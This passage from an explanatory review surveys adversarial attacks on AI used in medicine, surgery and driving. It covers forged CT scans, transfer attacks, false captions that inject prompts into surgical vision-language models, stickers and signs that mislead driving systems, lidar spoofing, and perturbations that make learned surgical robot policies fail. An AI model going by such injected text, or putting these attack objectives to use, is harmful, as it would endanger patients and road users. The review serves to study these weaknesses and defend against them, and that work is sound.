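so every pixel outside the lesion keeps its original value. While computing δ, the method also penalises changes to the local texture, which makes the result harder to see. Li and colleagues tested it on photographs of skin lesions and retinas, and report that it was better hidden and transferred better to unknown models than the existing attacks they compared it with. It avoids the widespread changes that Ma and colleagues blamed for easy detection. It can't leave the classifier's features untouched, though, because the final answer depends on them, so a detector trained on attacks of this kind might still find a trace.

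### How much the substitute model matters

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, consider black-box attacks the most realistic kind for medicine. They studied what makes a perturbation transfer from an attacker's substitute model to the target model. They tested models that detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, disease in chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. They tuned the size of the perturbation so that it would transfer as well as possible while staying hard to see.

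Developers rarely have enough medical images to train a big network from scratch, so they start with one pretrained on ImageNet, as Finlayson's team did. Two models that start with the same weights may still have much in common after separate medical training. Bortsova and colleagues found that pretraining could "dramatically increase" the success of attacks transferred from one model to another, even when their designs differed. The more pretraining improved a model's accuracy on a task, the better the attacks transferred.

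The models that gain the most accuracy from pretraining are also the most vulnerable to attack. Developers could make attacks harder by training from random weights, but the models would then be less accurate for every patient, including the vast majority whom nobody is trying to harm.

Attacks transferred considerably less well when the substitute and target models had learned from different images, and a difference in network design reduced their success further. Most earlier studies had trained both models on exactly the same images, so their black-box results probably overstate what an outsider could do to a model trained on a hospital's private records.

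Attacks computed on one model can be much less effective against a model with a different design. In the malaria study, Hasan and colleagues computed perturbations on MobileNetV3 and gave the altered images to the compressed Swin-Tiny, which still classified 81% correctly. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and trained on the same malaria collection. In Finlayson's retina test, where the two models shared a design, the target classified almost no altered images correctly. The effect of a perturbation can thus range from slight to severe depending on the target, so a single black-box success rate for "medical AI" would mean very little.

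Bortsova and colleagues advise developers not to rely only on standard networks and public data, and not to publish design details. But withholding those details conflicts with medical practice. As Finlayson and colleagues noted, doctors and regulators judge a diagnostic tool partly by its published description, so the design of most such models will probably be public.

### Forged scans

All of these attacks leave the patient's condition visible in the image, so a doctor who looked at the altered X-ray would still see the collapsed lung. An attacker can instead change what the scan shows, which may fool the doctor as well.

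*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that adds or removes lung tumours in CT scans, which are three-dimensional pictures built from many X-ray slices. The software removes a small block of the scan and fills the gap with new tissue that fits the surroundings. One version was trained only on blocks that contained cancer, so it adds a tumour. The other was trained only on healthy blocks, so it replaces a tumour with normal-looking lung.

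Both versions are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which "adversarial" refers to competition between two networks during training, not to an attack. One network produces fake blocks while the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. An attacker doesn't need the weights of the hospital's diagnostic model, because the aim is to produce a convincing picture of a disease.

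Mirsky and colleagues hired three radiologists to read 70 altered and 30 authentic lung scans. Before they knew about the attack, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans contained an added tumour, and declared 94% of those with a removed tumour healthy. Even after learning that some scans were forged, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals, which leave no tumour for a suspicious reader to examine.

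Three readers are a small sample, and most of the scans they read were forged, which is very different from normal hospital work. The second result is still hard to dismiss, because radiologists in a hospital would have less reason to be suspicious than these three had.

A leading lung-screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered. Mirsky and colleagues describe this as an attack on machine learning. It falls outside the definition of an adversarial example used so far, because the alteration also changes the label a person would give the scan. The model read the altered scan correctly, but the scan no longer showed the patient's true condition. A model that perfectly resisted PGD should therefore make the same mistake, and the remedy would be proof that the scan had not changed since it left the scanner.

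Bortsova and colleagues considered such forgeries less likely than small perturbations because realistic images are hard to produce, the software may need a lot of training data, and the attacker has less control over what changes. The radiologists' results weaken the objection about realism, at least for lung tumours. Mirsky and colleagues also worked with few training samples, and note that labelled collections contain at most a few hundred scans.

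A forged scan is the most direct way to make people choose healthy tissue as a surgical target. Some findings lead straight to an operation, and a surgeon who trusted a false tumour could direct a working robot to the wrong place, although other tests might expose the error first. Mirsky and colleagues expect that a patient with a lung tumour added to their scan might face only repeated scans and months of worry.

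### False captions in surgical video

Text can mislead vision-language models (VLMs), newer systems that take images or video with a written question and answer in text. Developers hope these models will one day watch operations and warn surgeons of bleeding or a forgotten needle. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the question or the picture, and the model is misled by it or follows it as an instruction.

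Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four general-purpose VLMs on 100 short clips. (This is not the team that studied the RAVEN II robot.) The clips came from public recordings of keyhole surgery and colonoscopy, and the eight tasks were:

- finding a gauze sponge, a needle or a specimen bag left in the body (three tasks);
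- detecting bleeding;
- detecting polyps;
- naming the stage of the operation;
- rating the surgeon's skill;
- judging the "critical view of safety", the point in a gallbladder removal when the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to cut safely.

For the text attack, the researchers added a false sentence to the question, such as a statement that no sponge was present. For the visual attack, they placed a false caption in a corner of the video, worded like the output of another detection program. The caption appeared in the first frame, in the last frame, throughout the first half or throughout the whole clip. They ran every test three times. The table shows the share of correct answers.

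| Model | No attack | False sentence in question | Caption in first frame | Caption in last frame | Caption in first half | Caption throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

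A 30-second clip at 25 frames per second has 750 frames, yet a caption in just one of them reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy by about a third. A system that samples only some of the frames would give the captioned frame more than 1/750 of the weight if that frame were in the sample.

The text attack is the less convincing of the two. A surgeon may know things that the camera doesn't show, and a useful assistant should consider them. If the question includes the claim that someone has already removed the needle, the model can't distinguish a surgeon's claim from an attacker's. The caption is a better test because it contradicts what is plainly visible in the same picture.

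The unattacked scores also need careful interpretation, because in several tasks the correct answer was the same for all ten clips. Every sponge clip contained a sponge, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 1.00. The bleeding test shows that this is a real concern. Zhang and colleagues used ten clips that showed bleeding and ten that did not, each with a caption that claimed the opposite.

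| Model | Bleeding, no attack | Bleeding, caption denies it | Same attack, with written steps | No bleeding, no attack | No bleeding, caption claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Qwen and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised bleeding in every bloody clip, but they also reported it in more than a quarter of the clean clips even without an attack. With the false caption, Qwen reported bleeding in nearly all the clean clips. A missed bleed could delay treatment, while a false alarm could interrupt the operation or lead a surgeon who trusted it too readily to treat tissue that was not bleeding.

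The fourth column of the table shows the models' accuracy under attack when the researchers asked them to work step by step, assessing the fluid's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. This raised accuracy for Qwen and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro and lowered accuracy for o4-mini-high. The direction of these effects is uncertain because the test used only ten clips and three runs, so o4-mini-high's drop from 0.50 to 0.37 amounts to four answers.

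The intermediate answers also got worse, especially those about flow and quantity, while those about colour were less affected. Zhang and colleagues infer that the caption disrupts the model's perception of the scene before it reaches a verdict. That may be right, but the written steps are also output, so the caption could change their wording without changing how the model processes the image.

The team also tested two less obvious captions, one made to look like a readout from the operating equipment and the other in small red text. The fake readout reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy to 0.50, the same as the plain caption did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered all thirty questions correctly without an attack, still got 28 right (0.93) with the readout. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having a person watch the video is not a sufficient safeguard. An attacker who altered the signal between the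 endoscope and the VLM might leave the surgeon's own screen unchanged.

The team ran the tests in February 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since appeared. Resistance rose from 0.22 to 0.50 between the two Gemini versions when the caption was shown throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes pointed out that the caption did not match the video. Later models may do better still, so the figures above should not be applied to them without a new test.

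### Instruments and tissue

Researchers have attacked instrument recognition, one of the simpler tasks for surgical software. Ding and Möller (2021), in *Generating adversarial images to monitor the training state of a CNN model*, trained AlexNet to classify the tool in a picture into one of seven classes. The pictures came from Cholec80, a collection of 80 videos of gallbladder removals. The researchers took ten correctly classified pictures from each class and altered each one until the network gave it each of the six other labels in turn, for a total of 420 targeted attacks.

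Ding and Möller altered the pictures until the network changed its label, so they measured how much change was needed, not how often the attack succeeded. Some labels were much easier to produce than others, depending on both the original tool and the false one. The altered pictures looked normal to a person. Ding and Möller proposed using the size of the necessary change as an index of a network's robustness, to help judge whether it was ready for use.

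They also blended pairs of pictures showing different tools:

x' = (1 − T) · x₁ + T · x₂

As T rises from 0 to 1, the first picture fades into the second, and at some point the label should switch from one tool to the other. In about a third of the 4,200 blends, the network at some point gave the label of a tool that was in neither picture. The blends look strange, so they would make poor attacks, but they show how irregular the boundaries between the labels were. AlexNet was already old in 2021, and the size of the effect may differ in current networks.

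Ordinary conditions in an operation can also cause errors. For *SegSTRONG-C* (2024), Ding, Zhang and colleagues recorded da Vinci instruments moving in front of animal tissue, then replayed the same movements with artificial fog, fake blood or dimmed light. Networks trained only on the clear recordings outlined the instruments much less accurately in the disturbed ones, so a wrong outline during surgery doesn't prove that there was an attack. The winners of a public competition largely overcame this loss of accuracy, partly by training on artificially degraded images. They reached an average Dice score of 0.94, where 1 means the predicted and true outlines overlap perfectly. Their success doesn't show that their models would also resist a deliberate attack.

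Mislabelling an instrument is less dangerous than mislabelling the tissue it is about to cut. Researchers have built models that mark safe and unsafe areas for dissection, and Zhang and colleagues mention examples for gallbladder and rectal surgery. Fooling one of these models would be the most direct way to make software present the wrong tissue as safe to cut. Zhang and colleagues did not include marking these areas in their eight tasks, and Ding and Möller attacked only tool labels, so neither study shows how easily such a model can be fooled. The closest task that Zhang and colleagues tested was assessing the critical view of safety, and the VLMs were unreliable at it even without interference. When the view was poor, they recognised this in 43% to 83% of clips.

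Evidence from other medical images suggests that tissue-marking models would be vulnerable. According to Li and colleagues, Cui and colleagues manipulated the output of medical segmentation models by changing a small number of pixels. Endoscopic images can also be attacked. *Stabilized medical image attacks*, by Qi and colleagues, includes a frame of endoscopic video among its examples.

An attack on a tissue map would probably be more demanding than one on a single diagnosis. The attacker would draw a false map, t, with the label they wanted at every pixel, and search for a perturbation that lowers the total

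Σ loss(f(x + δ) at pixel p, t at pixel p)

over all the pixels p. A crude attack could scramble the whole map, but a surgeon would notice safe areas appearing in absurd places. To be believable, the false map would have to match the true one almost everywhere and differ only around, say, one duct. Most of the terms in the sum would then require the output to stay as it was, while a few required it to change. The false area would also have to stay on the duct as the camera and the tissue moved, with a new frame arriving 25 times a second.

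## What do the attacks on driving systems show?

An attack on a moving camera has to keep working across frames, and researchers have studied that problem mostly on cars. Driving is also the best-documented case of a neural network whose errors affect how a machine moves. Success rates depend heavily on whether researchers attacked a network on its own, a simulated car or a commercial product.

### The wrong lane

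Amos's example of a car driving in the wrong lane matches a real test. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes experiments that Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, ran on a Tesla Model S with software from 2018. The car's Autosteer function used a neural network to find lane lines in the camera picture and steered between them.

The team first tried to hide a lane line. Heavy noise added to a stored camera image removed the line from the network's output, but weaker noise made almost no difference. Patches on a real road also removed a line, but the team expected a driver to notice even the smallest patches that worked.

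Adding a false lane was much easier. Three tiny squares added to a camera image made the network detect a lane with high confidence. The team then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the car, with Autosteer on, followed them into the lane for oncoming traffic. The paper doesn't report the number of attempts, so the test shows that this failure could happen but not how often.

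These stickers looked enough like a lane line for the network to identify them as one. They were not a computed pattern like those that fool image classifiers. The driving software had no rule for rejecting a lane that led into oncoming traffic. The network itself did not change during the attack.

Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver could override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be ready to do so. Tencent Keen Security Lab published the reply with its results.

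### Faster than the driver

That defence works only if the driver has time to react. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, therefore counted an attack as successful only if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, drivers' average reaction time. To leave its lane, the car had to move 73.5 cm sideways on a highway and 28.5 cm on a local road.

Researchers attacked OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to ordinary cars. They used a patch of road surface, 5.4 metres wide and at least 24 metres long in the main test, with grey stains computed to bend the lane lines that the software's neural network detected. They tested the patch in four ways, each partly artificial.

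| Test | What was real | What was artificial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | OpenPilot and video from real roads | The patch, drawn into the video, and the car's calculated motion | The car left its lane in 97.5% to 100% of 80 scenarios, after about 0.9 seconds on average |
| Scale model | OpenPilot's camera and a printed patch | A paper road at 1:12 scale and a stationary camera | OpenPilot chose to steer 24.5° left, compared with 0.9° right without the patch |
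| Simulator | OpenPilot | The car, road and patch | Every run ended in a collision with a barrier or truck |
| Toyota Camry | The car and road, with cardboard boxes as obstacles | False lane lines, inserted directly into the software | The car hit the boxes in all 10 runs |

The Camry did not drive over a patch, because the researchers could not safely or legally put one on a public road. Instead, they inserted the false lane lines where the network would normally deliver its output. The run therefore tested what happens after the network is fooled, while the other three tests examined whether a patch could fool it.

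The Camry's other safety features did not help. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it used the same false lane lines. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged.

### How small errors build up

One misread camera frame hardly moves a car sideways. OpenPilot limited steering changes to 1.25° from one frame to the next. According to Sato and colleagues, a change of that size at 45 mph (72 km/h) shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm before the next frame arrives.

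If the following frames are false too, the shift grows quickly. Each frame increases the steering angle, a larger angle turns the car's heading faster, and the further the heading turns away from the road, the faster the car moves sideways. Suppose the steering turns the same way at its limit in every frame. The sideways shift after n frames is then roughly

0.3 mm × (1² + 2² + 3² + … + n²)

At 20 frames a second, that comes to 1.7 cm after a quarter of a second, 12 cm after half a second and 74 cm after 19 frames, or just under a second, which is enough to leave a highway lane. Nineteen separate shifts of 0.3 mm would have added up to less than 6 mm.

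Each movement of the car also changes the next camera image. As the car turns left, the camera sees more of the left side of the road and views the patch from a new angle, so the patch has to work from the positions the car reaches because of the attack. Sato and colleagues predicted those positions with a simple model of the car's motion while they computed the patch. Patches 12 metres long made this way succeeded in 66% of scenarios, while patches of the same length computed for random shifts and angles around a single frame never succeeded.

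The same loop normally removes errors. A lane-centring system measures how far the car is from the middle of the lane and steers back by some fraction, c, of that distance. Leaving out the delay in the steering, the rule for each frame is

new offset = old offset − c × measured offset

Take c as 0.1, again with 20 frames a second, and consider three cases:

- The picture is true again after a few false frames have pushed the car 20 cm off centre. The offset shrinks by a tenth in every frame, and a second later it is about 2.4 cm.
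- The picture shows the middle of the lane 20 cm to the left of its real position. The car moves 20 cm to the left and stays there.
- The false middle moves with the car, so that it always appears 20 cm further to the left. The car moves another 2 cm in every frame, or 40 cm a second, for as long as the attack lasts.

Feedback thus corrects an error in the car's movement but not an error in the measurement it relies on. Both effects appeared in the simulator, where cars that started off centre first steered towards the middle of the lane, then away from it once the patch took effect.

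An attacker can also use feedback from the victim's driving. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen and a rear-facing camera on a car that drives in front of the victim. Before the attack, they compute a set of patterns, each meant to cause a particular turn. During the drive, the camera records how the victim responds, and if the victim turns too little, the screen switches to a stronger pattern.

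In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack led cars with end-to-end models to a destination the attacker chose on 34 of 39 routes. Sun and colleagues also tested it on a small physical vehicle. The attack has to steer the car for the whole journey, because the car keeps replanning and may return to its original route if the influence lapses.

### From stop signs to real products

The best-known physical attack used black and white stickers on a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed a pattern that would work on average across many distances and angles. They restricted it to the surface of the sign and penalised colours a printer could not reproduce. Their network labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every stationary test and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a video filmed as a car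 approached at up to 20 mph.

The researchers had built the network themselves and knew its weights. They recorded the video with a smartphone, cut the sign out of each frame by hand, and used no driving software. When they cropped the pictures less carefully, the success rate for the chosen label fell to about 70%.

A car also has to find the sign in the whole scene, using a network called a detector. Lu and colleagues objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers did not work on detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version did. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving.

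In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how general such results were. They borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and tried three published methods for hiding stop signs and speed limit signs, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They did not know the cars' networks, so they computed the patterns on two substitute models.

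Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute, sign and car, 28 failed completely. The other two, which both targeted the same car's recognition of stop signs, each worked in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar academic models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that hiding a sign is harder than planting a false one partly because some cars remember signs they have detected. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while planting a false sign takes only one success.

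If the approach to a sign contains m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, then

chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If p is 50% and there are five moments, an attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of planting one. Most earlier studies reported the average success per frame, which would be 50% in both cases. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of the first formula to their own measurements of the stop-sign stickers, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker knew the network's weights.

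The formulas treat the moments as independent, but a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. That would make hiding a sign easier than the formulas predict.

Memory can't explain every failed attack on real cars, either, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the attacks fooled did remember stop signs. The cars' networks may have differed too much from the substitutes. The low speed of the test also favoured the cars with memory. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph. A car at that speed takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the attack had to keep the sign hidden for much longer.

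A surgical system with a similar memory of anatomy would make it harder for an attacker to hide a real duct but easier to plant a false one.

### Written commands and false distances

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked them with legible signs, a physical form of prompt injection. Their method searches for the wording and appearance of a sign, and needs only the model's answers, not its weights. It succeeded in 81.8% of cases on DriveLM, which reasons about road images through a series of questions, and in at least 87% of cases in the best tests with a real robotic vehicle.

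An attack's success could depend on the sign's colours as well as its wording. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, DriveLM correctly chose to stop despite a sign that read "Proceed". When the researchers changed only the sign's colours, it chose to drive on.

A driving system can't ignore all text, because some signs are genuine. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two tests with edited street scenes in which the user had told the model to drive straight ahead. In one scene the model turned right because of a billboard that read "TURN RIGHT", but in the other it drove on past a genuine "Road Closed" sign.

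Other attacks falsify distance measurements. Lidar measures the distance to objects by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and some vehicles work out their position by matching these distances to a map. An attacker can send false reflections with another laser. In tests on real ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three common positioning programs. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used only flat mirrors to create phantom obstacles or hide real ones.

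Such a reading does not lead directly to a crash. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, hiding an object from lidar can cause a collision if the vehicle gives lidar more weight than its other sensors and the attack continues almost uninterrupted at close range. A second sensor can also reveal the attack. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues made false reflections work even in streets full of distinctive objects, where earlier attacks often failed. They could still detect the attack by comparing the lidar position with data from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation and don't depend on reflected light.

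### The road and the operating room

Anyone can put a sticker, a screen or a mirror beside a road, but an attacker could hardly place a printed patch in an operating field, which is inside a patient in a room with restricted access. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes putting a dotted sticker on the camera lens instead, but someone would have to attach it to equipment that staff clean and handle before every operation. The digital video link between the camera and the computer is the likelier target.

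An attacker on that link can alter every pixel in every frame without printing anything, which avoids most of the difficulties that weaken physical attacks. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that, on recorded drives, a patch lowered one driving model's performance by at most 3.3%, while digital changes to the same model's input caused substantial damage. The failure of stickers on commercial cars is therefore weak evidence that surgical video is safe from attack. As with cars, an attacker who lacks the robot's model would still have to rely on a substitute.

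Distances are far smaller in surgery than in driving. A car has to move tens of centimetres to leave its lane, whereas Zhang and colleagues set a tolerance of 1 mm for the tip of a surgical instrument. An instrument moving in the wrong direction at 10 mm a second covers that distance in a tenth of a second, before any surgeon could respond. But if a policy outputs a small displacement at each step, the error from an attack grows only in proportion to the number of steps, whereas a steering error moves a car off course at an increasing rate. Stopping is also usually safer in surgery. A motionless instrument will rarely harm the patient within a few seconds unless there is bleeding to control, while other traffic may hit a car that brakes suddenly.

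Surgical robots have fewer independent ways than cars to check what the camera shows. A car may carry radar, lidar and a detailed map, although Sato and colleagues noted in 2020 that ordinary cars with lane centring generally lacked lidar and detailed maps. A surgical robot's joint sensors measure the instrument's position but not the tissue's. A scan taken before the operation can serve as a map, but organs shift and change shape when instruments touch them. The Camry's lane warning stayed silent, which suggests that a second safety program may fail along with the first if both read the same altered video.

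A surgeon has a better chance than a driver of noticing a wrong movement, because the surgeon is already watching the tip of the instrument closely. Drivers may not recognise the danger in time. When Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the patch took effect, even with its most visible version. But an attack on the car's camera can't change the driver's view through the windscreen, whereas a surgeon in a keyhole operation sees the tissue only through the endoscope. The surgeon could still see the instrument drift if the perturbation were invisible, but a forged image that showed the anatomy in the wrong place could deceive both the surgeon and the robot.

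## Can altered video make a learned surgical robot move wrongly?

In laboratory tests, the strongest attacks on a robot's video made learned surgical policies fail at their task every time. Making the instrument move in a direction the attacker chose was much harder. Jin and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, reported both results in a 2026 study. Its first version covered 560 physical trials, and the revised version, which adds tests of two defences, covers 620.

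### The robot and its tasks

The team used a da Vinci Research Kit, a version of the da Vinci robot that laboratories can program, and artificial tissue models called phantoms. In the debridement task, the robot's gripper had to pick up a small foam cube from a random spot on a soft, flesh-like surface and drop it into a container. In the suturing task, the gripper held a surgical needle and had to insert it into a phantom with a raised wound. An experienced operator recorded 80 demonstrations of debridement and 100 of suturing.

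The policies used images from a camera mounted outside the scene, not from an endoscope. A fixed camera probably helps the attacker, because much of the image stays the same between frames.

The researchers trained three kinds of policy:

- ACT (Action Chunking Transformer) outputs a short series of movements at a time.
- Diffusion Policy starts with random numbers and refines them in repeated steps, guided by the camera image, until they form a series of movements.
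- π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

The attacker knew the policy's weights and had the training recordings, but could change only the images.

### Disruption and steering as formulas

Since movements have no labels, Jin and colleagues measured an attack's success by the distance between movements. Let a be the movement that a policy outputs for the clean image, and a' its movement for the altered one. Each is a list of seven numbers, one per joint. A disruptive attack looks for the perturbation that makes this distance as large as possible:

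‖a' − a‖²

The bars and the square mean that the attacker squares the difference for each joint and adds the results, so a large error in either direction in any joint raises the total.

For a steering attack, the attacker chooses a shift b, such as a little more bend in the wrist, and makes this distance as small as possible:

‖a' − (a + b)‖²

It helps to write d for the change that the attack causes, a' − a. The steering distance then expands to

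‖d‖² − 2(d·b) + ‖b‖²

The middle term rewards movement in the chosen direction. The first term penalises all movement, including in joints the attacker wants to leave alone.

Suppose an attacker wants the wrist to bend 1° further and every other joint to behave normally. The table compares some possible effects of a perturbation. An attacker trying to disrupt the robot wants a high score, while one trying to steer it wants a low score.

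| Effect on the movement | Disruptive score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Wrist bends 0.2° further | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Another joint is off by 3° | 9 | 10 |
| Wrist bends 0.6° further, another joint is off by 0.8° | 1 | 0.80 |

The 3° error is a very good result for disruption but a very poor one for steering, because steering requires one particular joint to move while the other six stay still. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the robot can exploit whichever joint is easiest to disturb. The last row also shows that a steering score can improve even when the unwanted movement is larger than the intended movement.

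### Three ways to alter the video

Jin and colleagues pursued both aims with three kinds of perturbation. One is the universal perturbation described earlier, a fixed pattern that the attacker computes in advance from the training recordings and adds to every frame. Another is a per-frame attack, which uses PGD to compute a new perturbation for each frame while the robot is working.

The paper introduces a new attack, the temporal photometric attack, which imitates a change in lighting. The attacker trains a small extra network in advance, and during the operation this network generates the change to each frame in a single pass. The attack sets no firm limit on how much a pixel may change, but the training penalises any result that does not resemble an ordinary adjustment of brightness, contrast or gamma (the balance between dark and light tones). The picture can therefore change a good deal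 and still look as if only the lighting were different.

| | Fixed pattern | Per-frame attack | Lighting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce or load the change for one picture | 0.1 ms | 84 ms to 5.3 s | 4 to 20 ms |
| Similarity to the clean picture (1 = identical) | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.68 to 0.95 |

At 25 frames a second, a new picture arrives every 40 milliseconds. The fixed pattern and the lighting attack are fast enough to keep up, but the per-frame attack is too slow even against ACT, the fastest of the three policies to attack. Against π0 and Diffusion Policy, it needed between three and just over five seconds per picture. Delays like these visibly slowed the video in the tests, so an attacker would struggle to use this method on a working robot without being noticed. The per-frame results are best read as a measure of how fragile the policies are.

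The similarity scores suggest that "imperceptible" is accurate for the fixed and per-frame changes but too strong for the lighting attack. The lighting attack's lowest score was 0.68, which is a visible difference, though people might not find it suspicious because lighting varies during an operation.

### How often the robot failed

Each entry in the next table is the number of successes in ten trials.

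| Images given to the policy | Debridement: ACT | Debridement: Diffusion Policy | Debridement: π0 | Suturing: ACT | Suturing: Diffusion Policy | Suturing: π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Random noise | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Fixed pattern, disruptive | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Per-frame, disruptive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighting, disruptive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
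| Fixed pattern, steering | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Per-frame, steering | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighting, steering | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With random noise added to the images as a control, the policies succeeded in 40 of 60 trials, compared with 43 for clean images, so slightly degrading the picture was not enough to cause the failures. The attacks worked because the researchers had computed the changes to mislead these policies.

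Zero successes in ten trials does not prove that the policy had become useless, because a policy that still succeeded 30% of the time would fail ten times in a row about once in 35 attempts. The per-frame and lighting attacks, when used for disruption, produced 120 failures in 120 trials, which is much stronger evidence. The fixed pattern's effect is harder to judge. For example, ACT's drop from nine successes to eight at debridement, under the steering version, could easily be chance.

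The policies failed in different ways. With ACT and π0, the gripper tended to jump far past its stopping point early on. Diffusion Policy kept moving smoothly, but its errors built up until it missed the foam or held the needle at an angle that could snap the needle. The fixed pattern disrupted suturing more than debridement, probably because a small error in direction is enough to spoil the needle's entry. In some trials the needle pierced only one side of the wound.

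Jin and colleagues report an average fall of 61% in success rates. This figure is in percentage points. Averaged over all 36 combinations of policy, task and attack, success fell from 72% to 11%, a proportional loss of about 85%.

The text gives a 67-point drop in π0's success rate under disruptive attack, which is impossible because π0 succeeded in only 60% of its clean trials. The tables give a drop of 57 points. The text and tables agree on the drops for ACT (63 points) and Diffusion Policy (67 points). Even with the corrected figure, π0 lost 94% of its successes, a larger share than either of the others.

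### How far the steering went

Success rates are a poor measure of steering, because a robot can fail without going where the attacker wanted. Jin and colleagues therefore measured how much the attack changed the chosen joint's movement in the chosen direction, as a percentage of the joint's movement without the attack. A negative number means that the attack shifted the joint in the opposite direction.

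| Steering attack | Debridement: ACT | Debridement: Diffusion Policy | Debridement: π0 | Suturing: ACT | Suturing: Diffusion Policy | Suturing: π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Per-frame | 0.8% | −1.1% | −0.6% | 0.2% | −0.1% | −0.3% |
| Lighting | 4.6% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The per-frame attack was meant to steer the robot, but it disrupted Diffusion Policy instead. The policy failed all ten debridement trials, and the joint shifted slightly in the opposite direction from the one intended. Only the lighting attack pushed every policy in the intended direction on both tasks, and part of its advantage may come from being allowed to change the picture more.

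Suppose a wrist joint turns 0.5° per step for 100 steps, or 50° in all. The largest bias in the table, 4.6%, adds 0.023° to each step. If nothing corrects the error, the joint ends up 2.3° too far, which puts the tip of a 10 mm tool about 0.4 mm off target. With the 0.7% bias measured in suturing, the tip is off by 0.06 mm. Both errors are below Zhang and colleagues' tolerance of 1 mm.

An error in a sliding joint would be more worrying. If the same 4.6% applied while the arm pushed an instrument 50 mm forward, the tip would end 2.3 mm too deep. However, Jin and colleagues discuss the percentages in terms of the wrist, and they measured the smallest effects in suturing, where depth matters most. They attribute the difference to contact, since the wrist moves almost freely when it lifts foam, whereas the phantom resists a needle.

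These calculations leave out feedback, which may correct the error or make it worse. Jin and colleagues argue that feedback can turn small biases into large, unsafe movements, but their evidence is mainly visual. One illustration shows a steering attack suddenly pulling back the gripper during suturing and deforming the phantom. The project page of the first version, *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, has videos of the lighting attack with captions such as "Deepening the needle" and "Dragging fragment on the wound". The page labels the fixed-pattern video "Ineffective" and the per-frame one "Slow and ineffective".

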